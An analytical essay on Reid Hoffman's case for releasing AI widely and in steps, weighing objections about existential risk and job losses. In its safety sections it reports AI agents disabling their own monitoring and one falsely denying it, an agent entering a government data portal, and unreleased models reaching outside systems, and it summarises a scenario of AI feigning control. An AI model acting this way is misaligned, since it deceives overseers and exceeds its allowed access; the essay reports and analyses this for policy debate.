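# Reid Hoffman's "bloomer" optimism about AI and the objections on safety and jobs

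## Hoffman's argument in Superagency and the record of his interviews

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn and was among the first funders of OpenAI. On 28 January 2025, he and the technology writer Greg Beato published *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, a book arguing for optimism about AI. Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer", meaning someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good, provided that companies develop it quickly, release it widely and steer it along the way. Critics object on grounds of safety and jobs, and they disagree with Hoffman about whether governments should slow AI down.

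### Career and financial interests

Hoffman describes his career in the book's introduction, which Griscom's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* reprinted on the day of publication. He sat on PayPal's founding board, co-founded LinkedIn, and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. He gave money to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, led the first round of investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and served on OpenAI's board from 2019 until early 2023. He also invests in AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a conversational assistant called Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hoffman told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, that Inflection's founders later concluded a startup could not keep up in training large models.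 Suleyman then moved to Microsoft.

His interests have changed since then but are still in AI. On 27 January 2025, the day before the book came out, he launched Manas AI, which uses AI to look for cancer drugs. In June 2026 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'*, described him as an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. That month he told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election to its board. GeekWire (2026) reported that the company's filing mentioned no disagreement with management, and Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026) reported that he was leaving to concentrate on Manas. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, dated the departure to December 2026.

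Hoffman urges companies to release AI early and widely, and he has money in companies that do. He acknowledges in the introduction that some readers will say his roles give him a lasting incentive to oversell the benefits and play down the dangers. He answers that he invests because he believes AI can help humanity, that his work has let him watch the progress at first hand, and that he looks out for dangers because he wants the technology to succeed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* records a public conversation in New York in which he addressed a similar charge. People had told him that he warned of an economic race with China "as an industrialist" who wanted a free hand. He replied that he was speaking for society as well as for industry, and he cited DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had just startled the markets, as evidence that the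 race was real.

Hoffman's introduction leaves out a fact in his favour. His original gift to OpenAI bought no shares, and a spokesperson told Goldman that his later stake belongs to his nonprofit foundation, so any gain will pay for philanthropy. He could still profit personally from Manas and the Greylock investments. His main defence is that he is sincere, but a person can invest out of honest conviction and afterwards find contrary evidence harder to see. These interests do not make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to give less weight to the parts that rest on his own word, such as his assurances about how carefully AI companies listen to the public.

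### The argument of the book

Reduced to its steps, the case that Hoffman and Beato make is roughly this:

1. Fears about AI are at bottom fears of losing human agency, meaning people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives.
2. Earlier technologies aroused the same fears and then widened agency.
3. Nobody can reliably stop a technology that it is possible to build, because companies and countries compete.
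4. Hands-on access for billions of people spreads the gains.
5. Developers should therefore release AI widely and steer it as they learn, a method that OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

Hoffman and Beato treat different fears about AI as concerns about agency, which makes the historical record look relevant to all of them. Hoffman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that worries about personal data, misinformation and jobs are all agency concerns, and to Goldman he added the fear of killer robots. The description suits privacy and employment well but suits extinction poorly. Although extinction would also end people's agency, what frightens them about it is death, and the history of the telephone gives them no reason to be less afraid of that.

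Much of the introduction to *Superagency* recounts past fears about new technology. Fifteenth-century critics of the printing press predicted heresy and misinformation. Critics of the car thought it was destroying family life. The power loom met violent opposition. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported that labour experts expected automation to increase the number of "permanently unemployed", and by the mid-1960s congressional subcommittees were holding hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will. Hoffman and Beato reply that American unemployment was lower when they wrote than in 1961, and that personal computers and smartphones brought self-determination where people had feared being controlled.

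The examples are real, but they are a favourable sample because they come from technologies that societies tried and chose to keep. Hoffman conceded to Goldman that cigarettes and opioids are harder cases for anyone who wants to let the market choose. He also holds that the printing press led to nearly a century of religious war. The history therefore supports something like the claim that new technologies usually turn out well in the end, and the introduction does say "usually". Whether that is good enough depends on whether people can repair the damage done in the meantime. Hoffman and Beato know that many AI researchers think AI is different in kind from earlier technologies, because it may soon act on its own and against human intentions. They respond that people need to match the speed of change by taking part in how developers define and build AI. That is a good reason to take part,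 but a weak reason to think that the precedent of the car will hold for a machine that can make decisions.

*Superagency* argues that AI cannot be stopped because agreeing to ban a technology is hard for a group, harder for a nation and harder still for the world, and the difficulty grows with the power of the technology. Goldman asked why humanity could not decide for itself how much pain to accept. Hoffman answered that he had never seen it happen, since some people have a right to offer new products and others a right to adopt them. But if competition is strong enough to defeat a ban, it should also make steering difficult, because a company that moves more slowly and carefully faces the same rivals. Hoffman thinks competition helps. In an interview that appeared as AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic listen to users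 closely because each could lose them to the other. Competition does seem to help with faults that annoy customers, but it is less clear that it helps with harms to other people.

The book's title refers to the step about wide access. A November 2025 review, also titled *Superagency*, quotes the definition of superagency as "what happens when a critical mass of individuals, personally empowered by AI", begin to have effects that compound through society. Hoffman usually illustrates this with a doctor's car. People who buy cars can travel further. Once doctors have cars too, they can visit a sick child who cannot leave the house, and the family benefits even if it has no car.

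A family without a car can also be harmed by other people's driving, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that other people's new powers will have good effects. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make a related point in the podcast episode *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'* (2025). They argue that for Hoffman and Beato "the public" effectively means users, so people must adopt a product to have any say in it, although software also affects people who never use it. When the investor Esther Dyson asked Hoffman at the Council on Foreign Relations about predatory business models, he granted that giving superpowers to bad things is a problem, and suggested that rules should apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the underlying technology.

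At the same event, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the separate question of who collects the gains. He cited *Power and Progress*, in which the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that innovation tends to concentrate wealth unless political institutions protect the public. Hoffman answered that wealth was concentrated before industry existed, and that mass-market technology reaches everyone in the same form. His example was that the head of Apple and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. But equal access to a product does not give people equal shares of the profit from it. Hoffman appeared to accept that access alone would not be enough, since he then recommended partnerships between government and industry, with auditors to check what AI developers do.

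### The interviews of early 2025

Hoffman explained the book to many interviewers within a few weeks. Fortune (2025) also carried his interview with the Associated Press on 27 January, the same day he gave a talk at the Wharton business school. His interview with Griscom for the *Next Big Idea* podcast was due out on 30 January. Michigan Public's *The tech bro who wasn't on Trump's inauguration stage* (2025), a radio conversation partly about his politics, followed on 31 January. He also called himself a bloomer in Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*. In March he appeared at an event held by the debating organisation Intelligence Squared and recorded a discussion with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2025), much of it about China.

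The episode notes for *Hard Fork*, The New York Times' technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, do not mention Hoffman from late November 2024 to late March 2025. Nor do the episode titles that The New York Times published from then until the end of May. The January notes name Sasha Luccioni as the guest on the 17th, Chris Hayes on the 24th and Jordan Schneider on the 31st. These listings do not cover every month, and some leave out the guest's name. Hoffman did discuss the book on The Kevin Rose Show, whose name resembles Roose's, in the episode *Unlocking AI's Potential*.

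### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman and Beato sort opinion about AI into four camps, though Hoffman's spoken descriptions of the camps differ from the written ones. The consultancy McKinsey has since used the same names, with its own definitions, to classify American employees.

| Camp | The book, according to the *Superagency* review | Hoffman at the Council on Foreign Relations | Survey by McKinsey |
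|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | In the worst case, superintelligent AI with aims of its own might destroy humanity | The robots are coming for us, so do everything possible to stop AI | Generative AI will not align with human values, whatever the method of deployment |
| Gloomer | Doomers distract attention from near-term risks: lost jobs, disinformation, bias | AI is inevitable, but it will be bad and will cost many jobs | Generative AI needs close monitoring and control above all else |
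| Zoomer | The gains will greatly exceed the risks | Build as much as possible, as fast as possible | Developers should have charge of AI, for the sake of speed |
| Bloomer | AI can increase human progress but needs mindful development | Accelerate, but be smart about the risks | Generative AI needs development in steps, with varied contributions |

The meaning of "gloomer" changes the most. In the book, gloomers think present harms deserve more attention than speculative ones. At the Council, the term referred to a forecast, and the account of the Wharton talk in Knowledge at Wharton is similar, with gloomers expecting an inevitable march towards job loss and human displacement. The New York Academy of Sciences, summarising the book, says gloomers want strict regulation but do not reject AI. A person can easily hold one of these views without the others. Someone who campaigns against biased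 hiring software, for example, presumably thinks the bias is avoidable and so is not a fatalist. The difference matters because Hoffman's history of new technologies responds to fatalism but does not address the campaigner's complaint about a particular product.

"Doomer" has a similar problem. Hoffman said at the Council that he was not calling anyone names, because "this is how they call themselves". Some may, but *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explanatory page on AI safety, notes that people often use the word as an insult, and that it covers views as different as "extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices" and "extinction is highly probable". Some heads of AI laboratories hold the milder view, and they are plainly not doing everything possible to stop AI. Hoffman's own opinion of the danger is hard to determine. He told the Associated Press that "some version of superintelligence"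 already exists, and within days he said at the Council that it was not at all clear that anyone would get there. He may have meant superhuman skill at particular tasks in one case and general superiority in the other.

Bender and Hanna believe that "gloomers" probably means people like them. They complain that the book misstates what such people want and later merges them with the doomers into a single party that would regulate everything to a halt. Bender and Hanna set out to ridicule the book, but a friendlier notice from the Association for Talent Development, ATD (2025), also reduces the four camps to two, pessimists and optimists. The four camps leave out Bender and Hanna's own position. All four assume that AI will be powerful, while Bender and Hanna doubt that it can do much of what Hoffman expects.

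The survey figures are weak evidence that most people side with Hoffman. McKinsey counted 39% of employees as bloomers, 37% as gloomers and 4% as doomers. But a person could believe both that AI needs close monitoring and that developers should build it in steps with varied contributions, so the near-tie between bloomers and gloomers may reflect a choice between compatible views. The doomer figure is low because the definition requires believing that AI will fail to align with human values no matter what anyone does.

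Hoffman's scheme separates the fear of extinction from the fear of nearer harms, which public argument often runs together. But only the bloomer's definition includes a qualification, which makes the other three groups look one-sided and the bloomer look like the sensible middle. Hoffman is not in the middle on speed. At the Council he spoke of an AI medical assistant on every smartphone and said that the suffering between now and its arrival is "all on us" for not building it sooner, which a zoomer could also say. The Kirkus review of *Superagency* calls the book's ideas "industry-friendly" and lists among them permissionless innovation, the practice of launching products without asking for approval first. Bloomers differ from zoomers in believing that giving AI tools to a wide range of users is the "fastest and most effective way" to make them safer and fairer, as the review quotes from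 the book. A person could share all of Hoffman's hopes for AI and still think this causal claim is false.

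## Does releasing AI in steps make it safer?

Hoffman believes that wide use makes AI safer through a repeating cycle. A developer releases a useful but imperfect version. Many people try it, often for purposes the developer never thought of, and some run into faults. The developer studies the faults, corrects what it can and releases another version, usually a more capable one, which people then use in new ways. In *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, an online reprint of the book's introduction, Hoffman prefers this cycle to a master plan because it lets developers change pace or direction when new evidence calls for it.

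### Where the method came from

OpenAI named iterative deployment and adopted it because of a view about how AI progresses. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposed releasing weaker systems first, to have fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right" and to let people and institutions adapt while the stakes were fairly low.

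OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the method to a change in the company's expectations. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak models as if they were much stronger. It gives this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and therefore sees studying the current model as the way to make the next one safe.

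Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy work, disputes this history. He replied that the company released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so its launch was already iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, iterative deployment can be quite cautious. "Releasing in steps" can mean giving one model to gradually larger groups, as with GPT-2, or giving everyone a series of models. Hoffman mostly means the second, which offers less protection because each new model reaches the whole public at once.

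Hoffman prefers public use to private testing mainly because of the history of the car. He told Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI 'Superagency'* that people can drive at 70 miles an hour because engineers improved brakes, seat belts and car bodies, and that they learned what to improve only "by going down the road". In Marketplace's *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said that anyone who demands proof of zero danger before getting into a car will never reach the supermarket. The book's AI example, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, is ChatGPT, whose early versions made up information and responded badly to some prompts. Hoffman and Beato think that only large-scale use could have revealed those problems.

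### A rare fault in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one of every 100,000 sessions. A private test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 is roughly 0.905. Over ten million public sessions, the fault will occur about 100 times, and the developer will almost certainly hear of it.

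A laboratory could narrow this gap by running more test sessions, which software can automate. About 300,000 sessions would give it a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But those sessions would include only the situations that somebody had thought of. The variety of public use probably matters more than the number of sessions, and it is harder to reproduce in private.

The main objection follows from the same figures. The public will encounter the fault after 100,000 sessions on average. If a single occurrence does irreversible damage on a large scale, the developer will learn what was wrong too late to prevent or repair that damage.

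Private testing does not solve this problem either. To keep the chance of disaster over ten million sessions down to 1%, developers need a fault rate of no more than one in a billion sessions. They would need about three billion test sessions without a fault to establish that rate with 95% confidence. Because that much testing is not feasible, developers would need to understand why a system behaves as it does to address such rare faults.

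Stepwise release should improve safety when people notice a model's faults, can recover from them, and can correct them before a more capable model brings worse ones. An invented fact in a chatbot's answer usually meets these conditions, at least if the user checks it. The conditions are harder to meet when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy and modify the model and the developer cannot recall it. Hoffman accepts this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies should be cautious about publishing weights, since somebody could adapt a model to give advice on biological weapons.

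Noticing a fault also does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. In the same conversation, Hoffman recalled that car makers resisted seat belts until others pushed them to accept them, so even in his favourite precedent, progress took outside pressure as well as experience. Later versions can also be worse than earlier ones. Shortform cites 2025 press reports that the newest systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek answered between 33% and 79% of factual questions wrongly, much more often than their predecessors. These figures depend heavily on which questions the testers choose, but they are evidence against assuming that each release fixes the faults of the last.

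### Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks releasing AI in steps fails because people could not recover from the fault that matters most. On the *Hard Fork* episode *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (12 September 2025), he discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and argued that developers' ability to make AI more capable has run far ahead of their ability to control it. He took chatbots that encourage harmful behaviour as evidence that this gap already exists. He thinks a system far more intelligent than people would cause human extinction, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

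His co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connected this to learning from experience in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). He argued that AI systems are hard to predict because developers grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that with superintelligence developers would get no second try.

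Neither man was answering Hoffman, but they would read the same events very differently from him. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice and its developer fixes it, Hoffman can count the fix as a success for the cycle of release and correction. Yudkowsky can reply that the developer did not see the fault coming and could not make even a weak system do as intended. Both descriptions are fair. The fix shows that developers can correct faults after they appear. If a system were too powerful to correct, however, developers would have to get it right beforehand, and a record of successful fixes is not much evidence that they can. This objection does not depend on Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that extinction is nearly certain. Even a few percent chance of extinction would make learning from accidents a poor plan for such systems.

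Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that people would notice the faults or have time to correct them. He explained why on 11 April 2025, in the Hard Fork episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*. In his group's scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over the programming at an AI company and then the research, after which methods improve about 25 times as fast. He gave even odds that AI able to do all the programming by itself would exist by the end of 2027, and thought the acceleration after that might easily be five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In the ending he considered most likely, the AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, pretend to be under control, and stop obeying "when it counts".

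This undermines the arithmetic above, which depends on the fault occurring at random. A system that behaves well only while people are watching, or only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly, might produce no faults in ten million public sessions, so wide use would make people more confident in it without making them safer.

The speed of improvement matters too. If methods improve 25 times as fast, a year's worth of improvement takes about two weeks. If a developer needed three months to find and correct a fault, its model would by then be more than six years out of date at the old pace. In the scenario's happier ending, the company spends a couple of months and much of its computing power solving the problem before going further.

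Many people find the scenario far-fetched. On the programme, Kevin Roose read out an email from the MIT economist David Autor, who thinks today's language models lack essential parts of human thought and that making them larger won't supply what is missing: "I just don't believe that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly." Kokotajlo agreed that further breakthroughs are necessary and said the scenario includes several. If Autor is right, Hoffman has more time, which helps him, but the lessons of today's models are less useful because the dangerous system would be of a different kind. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In its 2023 statement, it also expected the last stages of the transition to happen quite quickly, when a method based on gradual change would help least.

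Hoffman has not ignored these worries. Asked at the Council to argue the doomers' case, he gave a fair version of it, saying that machines that think much faster than people may come to see people as obstacles. His replies mostly concern how likely the danger is. He doubted that superintelligence will necessarily arrive, and he said that academics who are frightened by the scale of modern AI do not fully understand how it works at that scale. When the Associated Press asked about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now considers AI a threat to humanity, Hoffman said he compares risks with that of driving to the airport and does not worry much about any of that size. He told Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, that he would put more energy into steering if a risk might be existential, meaning that it threatens human extinction or a permanent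 collapse of humanity's prospects.

More steering is a reasonable response if steering works, but that is disputed. Hoffman himself makes an exception to iterative deployment. He told Marketplace that society should act now to prevent the most catastrophic outcomes, such as terrorists or rogue states gaining dangerous powers, and deal with other faults through dialogue and monitoring. He leaves misaligned AI out of the exception because he thinks it very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. His position on the worst outcomes therefore rests mostly on that estimate rather than on iterative deployment.

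### Whether AI lowers the total risk

Hoffman's second argument, which would hold even if AI carried some risk of extinction, is that people should judge AI by its effect on all existential risks together. *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, a set of notes on one of his video interviews, lists pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and asteroids as dangers that humanity already faces. AI adds a new danger but could help with many of these. On Marketplace he said that only AI could detect and analyse a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 and produce vaccines quickly enough, and that too much caution about robots would therefore leave people more exposed to disease.

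The form of the argument is sound, but it requires AI to remove more risk than it adds. To use made-up numbers, suppose the other dangers carry a 2% chance of existential catastrophe this century and AI would halve it. AI's own risk must then be below one percentage point. If it is half a point, the total falls from 2% to 1.5%. If it is three points, the total doubles to 4%. In general, if the other risks add up to *B* and AI removes a fraction *r* of them, AI's own risk must be smaller than *r* × *B*. Even if AI removed all the other risks, its own would have to be smaller than *B*. (Adding risks like this is accurate enough when all of them are small.)

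Hoffman gives no figures for any of these quantities. According to the notes, when asked how much AI improves humanity's chances, he answered, "A lot better." The book's introduction expresses the hope that AI will reduce the threats of nuclear war and pandemics, again without numbers. His comparison with driving to the airport is the closest he comes to a threshold. It is hard to apply because one drive is far less risky than a lifetime of driving, and a car crash does not kill everybody.

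AI may also not reduce the other risks by much. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe in which people lose control of AGI, and a further 6.0% chance of one that involves AGI without loss of control. These estimates are personal judgements and could easily be several times too high. But the main dangers the paper considers in the second group are nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe, and Hoffman counts both among the dangers AI would reduce. He partly agrees with the paper's concern. He told Masters of Scale that AI also gives superpowers to terrorists, criminals and rogue states, who have every incentive to adopt it early.

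Even if AI lowers total existential risk, getting it sooner isn't necessarily better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI gives researchers longer to make it safe but leaves humanity without its protection for longer, especially against future technologies such as synthetic biology. The paper concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to other risks, and to increase it when the risk from AI is low.

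If the 2% in the example above is spread evenly over the century, AI removes a hundredth of a percentage point of risk each year, and a ten-year delay adds back a tenth of a point. If the extra decade of research would cut AI's own risk from 0.5 points to 0.3, waiting would be worthwhile, even though releasing AI today would also lower the total risk. The even spread is a simplification. If biological dangers are growing, less of the 2% falls in the first decade, and the delay adds less than a tenth of a point.

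Protection against pandemics may not require releasing AI widely. Public health agencies and vaccine researchers could use powerful systems under supervision while the public used weaker ones. The total-risk argument therefore supports building certain kinds of AI more strongly than it supports giving everyone the most capable models early.

### Agents and unreleased models in 2026

Both sides could cite events from 2026. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the cases dated from May or June. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to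 ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Hoffman's supporters can fairly say that learning from experience should look roughly like this. The warnings came while people could still recover, OpenAI told the public about them, and it changed its practices. If AI went straight from harmless to uncontrollable, there would have been no such warnings. But an agent that denies what it did is a small example of the problem Kokotajlo described, and a company that cannot explain a fault cannot be sure it has fixed it. Disclosure could also be slow. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it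 until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

OpenAI also had to pause training to make its corrections. In August an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research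 to staff use and again before release.

The pauses support the idea that a developer can steer AI development. They also suggest that capability had been growing faster than the company could correct faults, or it would not have needed to stop. Public release did not expose either fault, because the public had never used the models. The August model also had effects outside the company even though it was kept private.

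The most capable models may now stay private for longer. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. They work with AI at scale every day, so Hoffman's remark about frightened academics does not apply to them. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

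A laboratory can still learn about its stronger models from public use of weaker ones. It can see how people try to misuse AI, which monitoring tools work, and which faults recur across generations. But it cannot discover faults that appear only in the stronger models this way, and the lessons presumably become less reliable as the gap between public and private models widens. Kokotajlo's scenario is an extreme case, since the decisive changes happen among thousands of AI systems doing research inside one company.

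OpenAI foresaw part of the difficulty. Its safety principles allowed that some models might be too risky to release normally, and that it might instead test them in controlled settings, give them only to trusted users, or use them to develop other tools for release. This could be called iterative deployment with smaller steps, but it gives up what Hoffman values most, millions of people using the technology as they choose. Outsiders then know only what the laboratories tell them. OpenAI itself decided what to disclose about the 19 cases it published, and when. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo has discussed a plan for the United States and China to be far more open about their AI research.

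## What happens to jobs?

Hoffman expects AI to take over some jobs, change most of the others and create new ones. In January 2025 he told Goldman that the transition "is going to be painful", as he thinks it has been with every general-purpose technology. His optimism is mainly about what workers can do in response.

He described that response the same month on Masters of Scale, a podcast he founded. The interviewer, Bob Safian, thought he was more likely to lose his job to someone better at using AI than to an AI alone. Hoffman answered, "how about that human be me?" He thought workers should learn the tools first, and that if their jobs disappear anyway, AI can help them find different ones. He expected machines to do better than people at jobs such as scripted customer service, and he hoped the new jobs would allow more creativity.

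In February, Delaney (2025) asked Hoffman how workers could influence their employers' use of AI (*LinkedIn Co-founder Reid Hoffman Believes AI Agents Will Be an Essential Part*). He recommended that they start using the tools and then talk honestly with management about what they wanted AI to do. He also warned companies against using agents to monitor how hard people work. Talking with management probably helps employees the company wants to keep but gives little protection to those it would rather do without.

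### From "bloodbath" to "Generation AI"

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, as Fortune (2025) reported. Safian asked Hoffman about this "white-collar bloodbath" that June in Masters of Scale's *Trump vs Musk, superintelligence, and the next wave of AI* (2025). Hoffman said nobody knows exactly what the impact will be. He agreed with Amodei that AI would transform a massive number of jobs over "a decade or three", and that people were underestimating this. But he said a bloodbath would mean losing a large share of jobs in a very short time, and he expected many years of people working with AI.

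His example was the spreadsheet, which eliminated the job of writing figures in a ledger while accountants moved on to broader work such as financial analysis. He added that replacing his own accountants with GPT-4 would be a disastrous mistake. The spreadsheet shows that a profession can survive the loss of one of its tasks, but the example doesn't tell us what happened to the ledger clerks. The point about GPT-4 is weaker, because that model was already two years old and its limits may not apply to better models.

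Hoffman also gave advice to graduates that month. In *Move fast and make things*, Hoffman (2025) wrote that he did not envy commencement speakers, who were addressing thousands of job-seekers just as AI leaders predicted bloodbaths. He was more cheerful in a video for students. According to Fortune (2025), he told them, "You are generation AI. You are AI native," and said this would make them enormously attractive to employers.

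In May 2026, students at several American campuses booed speakers who brought up AI, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Fortune, 2026). Hoffman called the booing a mistake in an interview with Rana el Kaliouby, whose investment fund he has money in (Masters of Scale, *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*). He said graduates should tell employers that they know AI better than the existing staff and can help the organisation adapt to it.

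Hoffman said the shortage of entry-level jobs was "not really because of AI", though "there may be some of that". He blamed global turbulence, overhiring during the pandemic and the difficulty of making remote work succeed. He had already blamed business volatility in January, in Masters of Scale's *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*. In April, in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026), he named tariffs and military conflicts.

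His tone had changed by September. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) criticised people who want AI at full speed for offering little to "a worker displaced in 2027" or to graduates in an unforgiving economy. He called decisions over the next 36 months crucial and said companies and governments should negotiate how AI's benefits will reach ordinary Americans.

Hoffman's advice to individuals hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but in 2026 he wrote about displacement as something that could happen the following year, and he asked more of institutions. These changes are consistent with his view that AI did not cause most of the slump so far, but they are also an admission that personal initiative will not be enough for everyone.

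### The power loom

Hoffman often cites the power loom as a technology that people feared and later accepted. Weavers in rural England stood to lose a secure craft that they practised at home for about thirty hours a week at middle-class wages, according to Quartz, which draws on the writer Brian Merchant. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* describes the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, as skilled workers who worried about what mechanisation did to people but did not oppose technology itself.

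Robert Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018) that earlier machines had created the hand-loom weavers' good years. Factory spinning made yarn cheap from the 1780s, which increased the demand for weavers and raised their pay. Their high pay then made it worthwhile to develop the power loom, which could replace them.

The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that a cotton handloom weaver earned roughly 20 shillings a week in 1806 and little more than 6 by 1830. Prices fell too, but by much less. The power loom cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the fall in earnings came before 1820, when Britain still had fairly few power looms. New workers were crowding into a trade whose simpler branches were easy to learn, and war disrupted the market for cloth. Competition from the power loom then kept earnings from recovering.

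British workers in general also waited a long time for their wages to catch up with output. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, find faster wage growth in the early decades, so the length of the pause is uncertain. If Allen is about right, a weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 when wages began to catch up, and by then few people could make a living at a handloom.

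Society therefore gained enormously in the end, but the displaced weavers did not necessarily benefit. James Bessen points out in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold in much greater quantities. This supports what Hoffman says about accountants. But the new jobs did not help the displaced weavers much, because the mills hired mainly women and young people, and older men who had worked handlooms were less likely to be hired.

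Hoffman seems to accept this. In the January 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, he imagined a horse groomer who wanted the change to cars to wait until after his own generation, and replied, "that's never the way it works." This is honest, but it means that the precedent is more reassuring for later generations than for the workers who live through the change. The comparison may also understate the disruption, since Knowledge at Wharton reported that Hoffman said in his Wharton talk that this transformation will be faster than anything else in history.

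A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose people in an occupation work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, so 2.5% retire each year. If AI halves the need for them over thirty years, the occupation shrinks by about 2.3% a year, and retirements can absorb this without layoffs. If the halving takes ten years, it shrinks by about 6.7% a year, and many people have to leave in mid-career. Hoffman's "decade or three" covers both cases. Even the slow one would do serious harm, because employers would hire almost nobody for thirty years.

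### Fewer first jobs

Kevin Roose argued that this was already starting to happen in his New York Times column of 30 May 2025, *For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here*. He pointed to unemployment of 5.8% among recent American graduates, and to technology companies that were automating junior work or had stopped hiring junior programmers. He and Casey Newton discussed the danger to entry-level jobs on that day's episode of *Hard Fork*. Neither the column nor the episode was a reply to Hoffman. Roose's evidence about companies came largely from conversations with people in the industry, who may be unusually quick to adopt AI.

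The Federal Reserve Bank of New York said that the job market for recent graduates had "deteriorated noticeably" in early 2025, and Fortune reported that 41.2% of them were underemployed, which usually means working in jobs that do not require a degree. These official figures do not show what caused the slump, and Hoffman's explanations fit them about as well as Roose's does.

Newton returned to the subject in a podcast series on how likely AI is to take large numbers of jobs. Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, interviewed Clara Shih, who left the technology industry's largest companies because she expects AI to remove the first few rungs of the career ladder. That forecast is hers and not necessarily Newton's. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

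If Shih is right, Hoffman's advice has a problem that better training cannot fix. If 100 graduates compete for 80 jobs and 40 of them use AI well, those 40 will probably all find work, so each of them was wise to learn. But if all 100 learn, 20 will still be unemployed. The advice helps individuals compete for existing jobs, but it helps graduates as a group only if their skills lead employers to create more jobs.

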